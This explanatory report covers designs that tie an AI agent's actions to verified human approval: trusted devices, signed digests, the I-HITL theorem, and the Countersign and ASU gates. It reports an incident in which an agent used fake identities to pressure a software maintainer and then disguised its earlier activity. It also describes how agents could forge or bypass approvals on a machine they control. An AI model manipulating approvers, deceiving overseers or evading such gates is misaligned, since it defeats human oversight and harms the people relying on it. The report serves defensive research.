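Enrollment ties a device to a named person so that a gate checking digital signatures can identify the signer. To enroll the finance manager, someone at the firm first confirms her identity, ideally face to face. Her phone then creates a secret signing key and a matching public key, which the firm uses to verify her signatures. The firm stores the public key with her name and a description of what she may approve.

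Anyone who can edit that record can become an approver. An agent with administrator access could add its own key, and a thief could phone the IT desk, claim to be the manager and ask to register a new phone. Adding or replacing a device should therefore have at least as much protection as the largest payment the device can release. The firm might require approval from two people already enrolled. Removing a device should be quick, because it only takes away the power to approve.

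Many people now sign in to websites with a passkey, a signing key that they unlock with a fingerprint or PIN. Some passkeys sync across all of a person's devices, so enrolling one might also enroll the tablet at home. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) recommends that approvers use passkeys that stay on one device.

Ganesan's main proposal, a design that has not been fully implemented, lets a person delegate limited authority to an agent without handing over their own key. The agent has its own key, held in separate secure hardware. The person reads a plain-language mandate and signs it with a passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, which of those actions need fresh approval each time, and when the permission expires. If the mandate lets the agent pass work to a second agent, the second agent's mandate cannot be broader than the first. For example,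 an agent that may pay suppliers up to €5,000 until Friday cannot authorize another agent to pay €6,000 or to keep paying on Saturday.

Before a vacation, a finance manager can appoint a deputy to approve payments for two weeks, with a limit of €20,000. The deputy should enroll a separate device. If the manager lends out her phone instead, the record will show her approving payments she never saw. The firm must also check that the deputy is independent. A clerk cannot stand in for the manager on the clerk's own requests. If a payment needs two approvals, the deputy must not already be the other approver, because one person would then give both.

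Some powers should stay with one person. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard for agents with an optional "override signer", a role only the human user may hold. The signer can authorize exceptional steps under conditions set in advance.

### Approvals relayed by another agent

Suppose a main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, which reports back that the finance manager has approved the timber payment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Under its rules, Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude (operators), and users. When Claude directs subagents, it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions with authority. By that rule, the subagent's message is a report that an approval exists,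 and Claude should look for confirmation before relying on it.

An operator can give users as much trust as it has itself, but no more. If a user's message contains text that claims to come from the operator or from Anthropic, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's authority unless something verifies the claim. Claude can be less wary when the text asks for more caution, and an approval gate can likewise be less strict about stop signals.

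A false approval is more dangerous when the main agent passes it down to its subagents. The main agent acts as their operator or user, so if a fraudster deceives it, the subagents may hear "finance has approved" from a source they have reason to trust. The gate can avoid the problem, whether the false approval is passed up or down, by accepting only the manager's signature on the payment. Any agent may then deliver the signature, because the gate's decision doesn't depend on what the agents believe about the approval.

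### When an agent tries to persuade the approver

An agent that cannot produce the approval signal can still try to influence the person who can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered such an attempt in July 2026 and described it in its *Incident Report*. AISI had set agents a cybersecurity exercise, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

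In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, where a maintainer must approve a proposed change before it enters the software. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

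Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behavior mainly to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agent thought the people were part of a fictional exercise. The incident shows that a current model can plan and sustain a campaign against an approver, but not how often agents do this in ordinary use. According to AISI, the margin of safety in several cases was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

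The maintainer faced an agent that could write to anyone under any name. A firm can protect its approvers better by making the gate the only channel for approval requests, so that an email or chat message urging the manager to approve becomes a reason for suspicion. Support from fake colleagues does not count toward approval, because the gate accepts signatures only from enrolled people. If the gate also chooses among several approvers and does not tell the agent which one, the agent cannot study that person in advance.

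A manipulative agent can use a detailed reason for refusal to improve its next attempt, but an honest agent needs the reason to correct its work. The approver can send the reason to the clerk, who decides how much to pass on to the agent. A resubmitted request should include its earlier refusal, or the agent can keep asking until someone approves. A second reviewer who doesn't know about the refusal and catches only 13.6% of dangerous requests would approve a dangerous one about 86% of the time.

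## Keeping the approval signal out of the model's reach

A gate that accepts only the finance manager's signature fails if the agent can operate the device that signs, or can get the bank to accept a different device as hers. Breckenridge and colleagues showed that agents could get past gates whose codes they could read, then worked out exactly what must be out of an agent's reach. They call a gate that meets their standard an inalienable human-in-the-loop, or I-HITL, because the agent cannot remove human approval from the process.

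### The parties and the two requirements

The definition involves a human, the machine the agent runs on, and a service that can carry out the action. At the furniture firm, these could be the finance manager, the office computer she shares with the agent, and the bank's payment server. The manager can communicate with the bank only by reading the computer's screen and typing on its keyboard.

Breckenridge and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the agent completely controls the computer. Planted text may have turned the agent against its owner, or the agent may have harmful aims of its own. Most real failures involve much less than this. They defend the assumption by noting that agents have already escaped from sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain them, and that language models can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers.

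They trust the service to decide which actions need approval and to carry out exactly the action the human approved. They can't trust a gate on the agent's own machine in the same way, because an agent that controls the machine could delete a file without going through the gate. To protect local files, a firm would have to put them behind a separate service that the agent cannot control.

The gate works in three steps. During enrollment, the service obtains a verification key, vk, with which it will check later approvals. To seek approval, it sends out a message m describing one action and receives a proof π in return. It then calculates Verify(vk, m, π), which equals 1 if the proof is valid for that message and 0 otherwise. The gate has to meet two requirements:

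- Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol and the human approves m, then Verify(vk, m, π) = 1.
- Approval-binding: whatever program the agent runs, it cannot produce a message m* and a proof π* for which Verify(vk, m*, π*) = 1 unless the human saw a request for m* and approved it.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a bank's gate is complete if the bank makes every payment, and approval-binding if it makes none. Approval-binding is a demanding requirement because it must hold even if the agent starts any number of approval requests, runs them at the same time, and interferes with enrollment.

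### Why the agent's machine is not enough

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can meet both requirements if everything between the human and the service passes through the agent's machine. They model the human's part as a set of instructions: read the request, decide yes or no, and, if yes, type whatever the protocol prescribes.

The agent can run a copy of those instructions on the computer. From enrollment onward, it sends the copy everything meant for the manager and passes the copy's answers to the bank. When the bank asks about the fraudster's payment, the agent sets the copy's decision to yes. The bank then receives the same messages it would have received if the manager had approved. Completeness requires the bank to accept them, so it pays, although the manager has seen nothing.

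A password wouldn't solve the problem, because the manager would have to agree on it with the bank through the computer, where the agent could read it. If she chose it at a bank branch instead, the branch would count as an additional trusted party, and the agent would still learn the password the first time she typed it. The proof assumes that the agent can follow any instructions the human can, so it wouldn't apply to a puzzle that only people can solve. But a gate built on such a puzzle would work only until a model learned to solve it.

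People and agents also make this mistake outside formal protocols. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts an incident in which two agents rightly distrusted an email, then checked with their owner by messaging a Discord account that the attacker might have controlled. The researchers also examined ten software packages that developers use to build or run agents. One had no built-in approval mechanism. They judged that the agent could reach the approval step in the other nine, usually because that step ran in the same process as the agent. They inferred this from how the packages are built and did not test it by attacking them. Developers can separate the approval step from the agent, but these nine packages don't do so by default.

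### What a trusted device must add

Breckenridge and colleagues next add a trusted device, which the agent does not control and which can keep secrets and sign messages. They then ask what the agent must be unable to do to messages sent to and from the device. A channel is secret if the agent cannot read messages on it, and unforgeable if the agent cannot alter those messages or insert its own. The agent can block or delay messages on any channel.

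Their main theorem states that a complete, approval-binding gate exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- Between device and human: the channel from the device to the human is secret, or the channel from the human to the device is unforgeable.
- Between device and service: the channel from the service to the device is secret, or the channel from the device to the service is unforgeable.

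The device must show the human something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the human that the agent cannot forge. The channel between the device and the service must meet the same condition.

A gate needs the conditions on both the human's side and the service's side. Without the first, the agent could read everything on the manager's phone and simulate her taps, which would let it impersonate her to the phone just as it impersonated her to the bank. Without the second, the bank could not tell the phone from any other source of messages, so even if the phone were secure, the agent could enroll an imitation phone running in software.

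The proof that the conditions are enough gives a protocol for each case. If the device has a screen the agent cannot read, it can show the manager the request with a fresh random code. To approve it, she types the code into the untrusted computer, and the device signs the request when it receives the code. The agent sees the code as she types it, but by then she has approved the request, and the code works only for that request. If the device has an input the agent cannot forge, she can confirm on the device.

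A service such as a bank can write a secret key into a card and mail it to the customer, which keeps the key off the agent's machine. The other method is attestation, in which manufacturer-backed proof shows that a signing key was made inside a genuine device and what rules govern its use.

The proof assumes that the agent cannot guess codes or forge signatures, which is reasonable for signatures and long codes. A guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so a gate that used six-digit codes would also have to limit attempts.

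### Enrolling a phone and approving a payment

Breckenridge and colleagues built a working gate, called Countersign, that uses an Android phone, an iPhone or a Ledger hardware wallet as the trusted device. If the furniture firm's bank adopted the Android version, the finance manager's enrollment would go as follows:

1. The bank's server sends her phone a random challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
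2. The phone's secure hardware creates a secret signing key and a matching public key. The secret key never leaves this hardware.
3. The phone returns the public key with a chain of certificates that leads back to Google. It also sends a statement, signed by Google, about the condition of the phone and the app. Both are tied to the challenge.
4. The server checks that the key is in secure hardware, that every use of it requires a fingerprint or similar check, that the genuine Countersign app created it, and that the phone's operating system is unmodified. It then stores the public key as vk.

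The agent's computer can carry all these messages without endangering the result. The agent can block them, but it cannot successfully substitute its own key because it cannot supply the certificates for it. The certificates do not show whose phone it is, and a fraudster can buy a genuine phone. The theorem assumes the link between phone and person, so the firm still has to confirm the manager's identity when she enrolls.

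When the timber payment comes up for approval, the steps are:

1. The server sends the phone a message with the payee, the account number and the amount of €18,400.
2. The app displays the message. It prevents other apps from drawing over it and checks that its own window is in front.
3. The manager reads the message and puts her finger on the sensor. The sensor reports to the secure hardware and bypasses the operating system, so software cannot fake the reading.
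4. The phone signs the exact text on the screen and obtains a new statement from Google about its condition.
5. The server checks the signature against vk and the payment it is holding, then sends the money.

Suppose the agent changes the account number on its way to the manager's phone, so that she sees the merchant's real account while the bank is holding a payment to the fraudster. Her signature covers the text she saw, so it does not match the held payment, and the bank refuses to send the money.

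### What makes a real device good enough

Four properties decide whether a device meets the theorem's conditions.

A trusted display is one on which the agent cannot show a false request. A hardware wallet's screen qualifies, and a phone app can qualify if the service can confirm that the app is genuine and the operating system intact. A browser window on the agent's machine doesn't qualify, because the agent can imitate it. A trusted display need not be private. Other apps on an Android phone may be able to read Countersign's screen through accessibility tools, which let software read and operate other apps. Reading the screen does no harm here, because Countersign doesn't rely on a secret code.

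A trusted input is one that software cannot operate. Fingerprint sensors and buttons wired to a secure chip qualify, but an ordinary touchscreen does not, because accessibility tools can also produce taps. Pressing a button conveys only "yes", so the approver needs a trusted display to know what she is agreeing to. If the manager instead types the payee and amount on a trusted keypad, a false display cannot change what she entered.

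An attested key comes with the manufacturer's proof that it belongs to a genuine device. Without that proof, the agent may have made the key itself. No one, not even the owner, can copy a non-exportable key out of the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets deliberately allow copying through a recovery phrase, a list of words from which the owner can rebuild the key after losing the device.

### When the approver wants the agent to approve

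A service needs the approver's key to be non-exportable if it can't trust the approver to keep the key from the agent. An honest finance manager would keep the key's recovery phrase to herself. A manager tired of approving forty payments a day might give the phrase to the agent and let it approve them all. The bank would then receive valid signatures and could not tell that she was no longer approving payments herself.

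Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak I-HITL guarantee, which holds as long as the human uses the device as intended, from a strong one, which holds even if the human tries to hand approval over to the agent. A device that provides the strong guarantee must not let its owner export the key, register a second device that the agent controls, or switch off the fingerprint requirement.

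The weak guarantee is enough for someone protecting their own money from their own agent, since they would gain nothing by cheating. An employer, bank or regulator may need the strong one. Under the strong guarantee, an approver who releases a fraudulent payment also cannot plausibly blame the agent for forging the approval. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that such signatures could serve as evidence of the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, though they add that a signature is not evidence that the approver was attentive.

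### From texted codes to hardware wallets

The table gives the researchers' verdicts on devices and apps in use today, together with their own.

| Device or app | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Human cannot hand over the key | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text or email | No | No | No | No | None |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | No | No | No | No | None |
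| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| World app | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Bank card reader | Yes | Yes | Yes (the bank installs it) | No | Weak |
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger wallet with the Countersign app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Countersign phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong (on iPhones, only if the operating system is intact) |

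Codes sent by text or email fail every test. An authenticator app, such as Google Authenticator, generates its codes on the phone, but during setup the service displays the secret it shares with the app, usually as a QR code on the machine the agent may control. The app also doesn't show which action a code will approve.

Of the methods that failed, push-approval apps came closest to passing. The app shows the action, and the user approves it with a fingerprint. Breckenridge and colleagues judged one example, Duo Mobile, at its strictest settings. Because the app is closed-source, they assumed that it signs what it displays, and only after the fingerprint check. It still failed because the service receives no proof that the enrolled key belongs to the genuine app. A service could obtain the strong guarantee on Android if it trusted Duo to check this. In ordinary use, these apps often fall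 back on texted codes or other methods that don't provide that guarantee.

The World app is part of an identity system that issues credentials to people after an iris scan. Its users normally approve an action by tapping the screen, which software can simulate. The proof sent to the service also does not cover the description the user read. Under a draft specification, the app's hardware-protected key would sign a record of whether a biometric check took place. If this were implemented, the researchers would consider the strong guarantee met for actions that a service has registered in advance.

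The bank card reader is a handheld device with a keypad and no connection to a computer. The customer inserts a bank card, enters a PIN and the payment details, and copies the resulting code into the computer. An agent cannot read the keypad or alter the code to fit another payment. But a customer who wanted to delegate approval to the agent could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and tell the agent the PIN.

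The Talisman, made by the security company Wultra, is a USB device with its own screen and keypad. According to The Paypers' *Wultra launches Talisman personal identity device*, the screen has two lines. That is enough for a payee and an amount, but would be poorly suited to reviewing an email or a long command. The table does not list every such device. OneSpan's *Digipass FX2*, for example, describes another that shows the amount, recipient and account number on its own display before the user signs.

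A Ledger wallet qualifies only with a purpose-built app, because none of the apps Ledger ships gives the service the necessary proof. Countersign's Ledger app signs with a key that never leaves the device's secure chip, and the user confirms by pressing two buttons or holding a finger on the touchscreen. The screen is on a separate device where the agent cannot run code, so this version does not depend on the security of a phone's operating system.

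Countersign's server has about 1,000 lines of code, and each app has about 150. The researchers tested the system from enrollment to approval on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. The tests show that current consumer hardware can meet the theorem's conditions, but not how the system would hold up in daily use at a firm. The researchers also leave aside whether approvers read the requests.

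### What a touch on a security key proves

A security key such as a YubiKey is a small device that a user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. It has a touch sensor but no screen. Its maker, Yubico, released new firmware in July 2026 and promoted it as a way to approve AI agents' actions. Yubico's product chief said that organizations "must enable dynamic verification of human intent" and that the new version "bridges that gap" (Yubico, 2026). Yubico's *Beyond the login*, a post for developers, suggests requiring a touch before an automated workflow changes a production database.

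An article carried by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standards, makes the strongest form of the claim, that touching the key to approve such a change proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action".

A YubiKey needs a touch to sign, and software can't fake that touch, so a signature shows that somebody was physically at the device. Firmware 5.8 also lets a YubiKey sign things other than logins. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* explains that the device creates a separate signing key for this purpose rather than using the login credential. The feature is still a preview for developers.

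The touch does not show that the person knew what she was signing. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, the device signs a request without displaying it, so the user sees only what the web page shows. If the agent controls the finance manager's computer, it can show her the payment to the timber merchant while asking the key to sign the payment to the fraudster. She touches the key, and the bank receives a valid signature for a payment she never saw. For this reason, Breckenridge and colleagues give security keys neither guarantee, although the touch sensor and the key storage both pass their tests.

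The claim is easier to defend if the manager uses the key with a computer the agent does not control, because that computer then serves as the trusted display. The bank can't tell from the signature which kind of computer she used, and Breckenridge and colleagues give credit only for what a service can verify. A firm that manages its own computers might reasonably accept the arrangement for its own staff.

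Yubico, IBM and the identity company Auth0 have proposed sending the approver the details of an action, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor, by a separate route. The approver then touches a security key to approve it. A post on Yubico's website, co-written by Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting, claims that such an approval cannot be "remotely manipulated". That would be true only if the approver read the details on a machine the agent doesn't control and the signature covered those details. Kodathala and colleagues note that CIBA, the messaging standard this design uses, returns a token that works for whoever holds it and does not carry the approver's signature over the details.

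Engineers have been trying to fix the missing display for years. The first version of WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, included an optional feature for showing the text of a transaction on the device. The feature was later removed, which Rusnak (2021) regretted because keys with screens already existed. One weakness of the original, according to Lindemann (2024) in *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, was that the device itself had to display the text, which in practice ruled out ordinary security keys. By then, browsers could show payment details for a user to approve with a key, but no equivalent existed for other actions.

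In the working group's thread *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, one participant wrote that nobody had ever deployed the feature in WebAuthn, apart from a short experiment on Android. A maker of a key with a screen, quoted in a reply by FlxMgdnz (2024), complained that the request reaches the device only as a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, so the device has nothing readable to show. The maker also understood that browser companies had not wanted to display a website's text in their own windows.

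Lindemann (2025), in *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion (see PR#2020)*, reopened the discussion of confirmation at the request of the FIDO2 working group, which works on security keys. The proposal would have the security key display the request if it has a screen, and the browser display it otherwise. The browser's display would not help against an agent that had taken over the computer.

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROPOSED Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026) sets out plans for the next version of its WebAuthn standard, due at the end of 2028. The new version would let security keys sign additional data. The charter names agentic AI as a use for this, but says the details of prompts "will not be normatively specified". The standard may therefore define how a security key signs an agent's action but leave open how the action is shown to the user.

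### A separate phone or a card on the agent's machine

Kodathala and colleagues found that a separate phone added nothing in their experiments. They built a gate that runs on its own server and sends a trusted card to the approver's phone. The gate generates this card, a summary of the tool call, without using the agent's description. The approver then signs with a passkey on the phone. For comparison, the researchers showed the same card on the agent's own machine and required no signature.

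The researchers ran 28 scripted attacks against five kinds of simulated approver, making 140 comparisons. The phone and the on-screen card performed identically in 137 of them. They also performed identically on all 609 pairs of tasks and attacks taken from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection.

The other three differences all appeared in an attack in which the agent tries to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. They came from an "allow similar" option that only the phone version offered the approver, not from the phone itself. The option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the simulated approver sometimes overlooked a changed recipient. But it raised the rate from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

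Kodathala and colleagues never let the hostile agent take over the machine's display, so the on-screen card was bound to do as well as the phone. They make this point themselves and call the finding a negative result. They also used no human approvers, so the experiments cannot show whether people read a request more carefully on a separate device.

Approving on a phone therefore helps more when the agent controls more of the machine. An agent that operates a desktop by reading the screen and moving the pointer could probably click an on-screen "approve" button without breaking into anything. An agent confined to a few narrow tools would have to escape its sandbox first.

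Secure hardware inside the agent's machine only partly solves the problem. Ganesan writes that such hardware stops a program from copying a key, but concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature. The agent passkey design checks this in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. For high-risk actions, the design requires approval on the human's own device, which that attacker would not control.

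Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worthwhile when the agent's machine may be compromised, or when someone may later have to prove the approval to a third party. The furniture firm would therefore have reason to require approval on a phone for large payments and changes to suppliers' bank details, while an on-screen card would be enough for an edit to the internal catalog. If the agent runs on a provider's server and the manager reads its requests on her own laptop, a phone adds less because the laptop is already a separate machine.

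### What the separation costs

A manager who loses her phone must enroll a new one before she can approve anything, because Countersign offers no backup of the key. A backup would let the owner hand the key to an agent, which would reduce the guarantee from strong to weak. The firm can reduce the delay by enrolling a second approver in advance. It should avoid letting her approve by texted code in the meantime, since an agent that can read the texts could then approve outputs too.

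The phone versions also depend on Google and Apple. A service accepts a phone because one of these companies vouches for it, so a mistake or a compromised signing key at either company could undermine every gate that relies on that company. The company's servers also have to be reachable. On Android, Countersign requests a new statement from Google with each approval, so an outage at Google could delay payments. A Ledger wallet, by contrast, needs its manufacturer's certificate only during setup.

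An attestation describes a phone at one moment and remains valid even if an attacker later takes over the operating system. Android repeats its checks, but the phone examines its system software only when it starts, so a takeover since the last restart can go undetected. On an iPhone, a takeover at any time since enrollment can go undetected.

iPhones have two further weaknesses as trusted devices. Apple does not tell a service whether someone has jailbroken the phone, meaning removed the restrictions built into its operating system. Apple also does not let an app require a face or fingerprint check on the kind of key it attests to. Countersign works around this by creating a second key that does require the check and having the attested key vouch for it. The service must then trust the app's claim about the second key, and that claim is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the operating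 system.

Android once had a better solution, a feature called Protected Confirmation. A protected part of the phone's processor displayed the request and signed a record of what it had shown, so the user did not have to trust the operating system. Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain. Breckenridge and colleagues urge phone makers to provide such a feature again. Until they do, a firm that doesn't want to rely on a phone's operating system has to buy dedicated devices.

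The furniture firm also cannot adopt this kind of gate by itself, because the bank has to change its servers to check the signatures. Services may prefer an easier response. Breckenridge and colleagues tested Circle's wallets for agents and reported their results to the company, which then added a warning against giving agents unrestricted access to email. The researchers consider the warning sensible, but it leaves the separation up to each user.

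Even a gate that meets both requirements leaves the agent some influence, because the agent can still delay or block messages. Suppose the manager approves a transfer from the firm's savings account and then a tax payment that depends on it. If the agent holds back the first approval and delivers the second, it could overdraw the account the tax is paid from, even though both approvals are genuine. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this problem to the service, which would have to check that the transfer had gone through before making the tax payment.

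## Tying the approval to the exact output

A trusted device can prove that the finance manager approved something. The gate must also bind her approval to one exact output, so that approving one payment cannot release another. Banks in the EU already have to do this for electronic payments. Under Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The bank must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering, and under Article 4 it may accept each code only once.

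The rule covers only the amount and the payee, which are most of what matters in a bank transfer. An email has recipients, a subject, a text and sometimes attachments, and any of these could cause harm. The rule is also looser for batches of payments. The code must be specific to the total and the list of payees, but there is no stated requirement that it cover each payee's share. Suppose the manager approves a batch with €18,400 for the timber merchant and €600 for the window cleaner. Swapping the two sums would change neither the total nor the payees. A gate for an agent should therefore cover every detail of the action.

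### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues take the payment rule as their model and set out seven properties that an approval of an agent's action should have:

- Independence from the agent: the agent cannot read, forge or give the approval, or control how the request looks.
- Binding: the gate carries out only the action whose digest the approver's device signed.
- Single use: the approval expires, and it releases one action at most.
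- Trusted display: trusted code draws the request from the action itself, different actions look different, and any words from the agent stay in one labeled area.
- A record outsiders can verify: anyone who has the approver's public key can check that her device signed this action.
- Limited scope: a standing permission covers only actions that match what she approved, except for details she deliberately left open within a limit.
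- Resistance to floods of requests: the agent cannot obtain approval by asking many times.

A gate can have some of these properties without the others. If the manager uses her phone to approve "this afternoon's session", the agent can't forge her approval but can use it for any payment that afternoon. If her phone signs the digest of a payment but shows her the agent's description of it, the approval is tied to that exact payment, but she may have misunderstood what she was approving.

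### From tool call to signature

ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, is the gate that Kodathala and colleagues used to compare a phone with an on-screen card. (In a step-up, a system asks for extra proof before a risky action.) The gate holds the credentials for the bank, so the agent cannot pay anyone directly. At the furniture firm, the timber payment would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends the gate its tool call, with the payee, account number, amount and reference. It may add an explanation, which the gate keeps separate from the call.
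2. The gate rewrites the call in a standard form and computes its digest.
3. The gate checks its policy and finds that the payment needs approval. It stores the call and gives the agent nothing except an identifier for the request.
4. The manager opens the gate's approval page on her phone and reads the trusted card, which the gate has drawn from the stored call.
5. She approves with her fingerprint, and the phone signs a challenge that includes the digest.
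6. The gate verifies the signature. When the agent asks again with the identifier, the gate marks the approval as used and carries out the stored call.

The standard form matters because a digest changes if any character changes. If two programs listed the same payment's details in different orders, their digests would not match. The gate therefore fixes the order and format. It also writes out file locations in full, allows only one amount and one currency per call, and refuses any call with an argument that isn't in the tool's definition.

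In symbols, let Δ be the call in standard form and H the function that computes digests. The phone signs c, where

h = H(Δ)

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

Here h is the digest of the call, the tag is a fixed label that marks the message as an approval, and id is the request's identifier. The gate uses the random number n only once, and g is the digest of a standing permission, or empty if the manager hasn't granted one. Changing any of these changes c, which makes the signature invalid. If the firm owes the merchant another €18,400 next month, the request to pay it will have a new identifier and need a new signature.

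Suppose the manager approves €18,400, and the agent then resubmits the call with the amount changed to €81,400. The new call has a different digest, so the gate reports a mismatch and pays nothing. If the agent submits only the identifier, the gate pays €18,400, because it uses its stored copy. The same check also stops honest corrections, so if the merchant grants a discount after the manager has approved, the agent has to submit a new request and the manager has to read a new card.

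A digest protects only what the call contains. When a call names a file to attach to an email, the manager's signature covers the file's name but not its contents, so someone could edit the file before the gate sends it. The gate can guard against this by adding a digest of the file's contents to the call, or by keeping its own copy of the file.

Binding would not have stopped the fraudulent invoice, because the agent's tool call contained the fraudster's account number from the beginning. The manager would still have had to notice it on the card.

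### What the trusted card shows

ASU's card lists every recipient and account in its title so that none gets lost among the smaller details. It warns the approver when the agent has never used a recipient before, which would have helped with the timber payment. The card puts values in quotation marks, makes invisible characters visible, and shortens long text with a warning and a button to expand it. It shows names chosen by the agent separately from the gate's labels. The agent's explanation goes in a closed box marked as untrusted.

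The manager can also tick "allow similar" to create a standing permission, which the gate writes from the payment she has just read. Later payments must go to the same payee and account, but the amount can vary up to a cap, and free text such as the reference can change. The permission has an expiry date and limits on the number of uses and the total amount. Her phone signs the permission's digest as part of the approval. Under the default policy, five actions or $200 within ten minutes trigger a new request that no standing permission can satisfy.

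### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues also used their simulated approvers to measure how much the card's source matters. In the 609 AgentDojo pairs, the agent described each harmful action as the one the user had requested. Harmful actions got through 54% of the time when the card showed only the agent's description, and 3% of the time when the gate produced the card. All of the actions in that 3% were ones the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

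The simulated approver in this test compared the whole card with what the task required and never missed a difference. The researchers describe this approver as better than any person. The result therefore shows that a trusted card contains the information needed to refuse, but not how often a busy manager would use that information.

A different simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one. The trusted card did not help this approver, and harmful actions again got through 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. For payments, where the payee, account and amount are enough to decide, it seems sensible to leave the explanation out. An approver reviewing a long command may need an explanation, but it would be safer coming from a colleague who has read the command.

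The tests also compared the full card with one showing only the payee and amount, the details the payment rule requires. In this comparison, the agent described its actions honestly, and the simulated approver was set to make mistakes, such as overlooking a changed name in an email address one time in five. The short card let through 20% of harmful actions, compared with 6% for the full card. The difference came from emails whose subject, text or extra recipient did not appear on the short card. The researchers chose the mistake rates, so the gap could be larger or smaller with real people.

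The results for binding depend much less on such guesses. An agent that changed the details after approval succeeded in every trial when the approval covered a whole session, and in none when it covered the digest of the call. In the second case the gate blocked the change by comparing digests, which doesn't depend on the approver's attention.

### Three assumptions behind the proof

Kodathala and colleagues also checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. They modeled an agent that can send the gate any message and see everything it returns, over an unlimited number of sessions. Their central result is that the gate carries out only actions the approver has already approved. This depends on three assumptions, and when the researchers dropped any one of them, Tamarin found an attack that broke the guarantee.

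One assumption is that the approver decides from the gate's part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. If she relied on the explanation, she could read "send 5 to alice" there and approve a payment of 500 to someone else. Her signature would still be valid for the payment of 500. No proof can establish this assumption, because it concerns what a person reads.

The proof also assumes that only a device's owner can enroll the first key in her name. Otherwise the agent could enroll a key before she does and approve its own actions. ASU prevents this by requiring a one-time enrollment token, which she receives through a channel the agent doesn't control.

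Finally, the page on her phone must show the card for the challenge the phone is signing. Otherwise, as with a security key without a screen, she could read one request and sign another. ASU's page comes from the gate, which the agent cannot alter, but an intruder on the gate's server could change the page. In a later dispute, the signature would prove which action her phone signed. To show that she had seen that action, the firm would also need evidence that nobody had tampered with the page.

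### Designs from Microsoft and Google, and CIBA

Other designs already tie approvals to exact actions, and Kodathala and colleagues do not claim the idea as their own. Microsoft (2026) introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source controls for agents, in April 2026, and in June the project adopted a design it calls action-bound approval. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit computes a digest of the whole action, uses each approval once, holds the action if any check fails, and does not accept a language model's output as a human approval. They tested the software and found it the strongest outside design they examined because it refused any action that had changed after approval.

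Microsoft's design leaves the display to whichever program uses the toolkit, so a careless developer could still show the manager a card written by the agent. The approver's device also does not sign the action. A smaller problem is that the toolkit's standard form writes decimal numbers the way Python does, and a checker written in another language would compute a different digest for three of five sample numbers. That mismatch would block a legitimate action, which is safer than allowing an unapproved one.

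Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. The merchant signs the final checkout, which the user sees on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The user's approval becomes a signed mandate containing a digest of that checkout. Before completing the sale, the merchant checks that the digest matches the checkout it issued. UCP, a shopping standard that can carry these mandates, requires merchants to reject any attempt to complete a purchase without a mandate.

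AP2 can also work while the user is away. The user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. The merchant can verify that the purchase falls within the limits, but no person has approved that exact purchase. The specification forbids the agent from presenting another set of signed limits unless the merchant or payment provider has rejected the last attempt. A compromised agent would ignore this rule, so the companies that receive the signed limits would have to enforce it.

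Kodathala and colleagues could not break the binding in AP2, but they found a weakness in its sample display. The sample card shows a name the merchant chose, but the signature covers an identification number, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

The proposal from Yubico, IBM and Auth0 builds on Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard that can be used for more than purchases. An extension lets CIBA requests include details such as a payee and an amount, but the program requesting approval supplies those details. If the agent controls that program, it also controls what the manager reads.

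| Design | What the approval covers | Who signs | Who supplies what the approver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | One exact action | The approver's phone | The gate |
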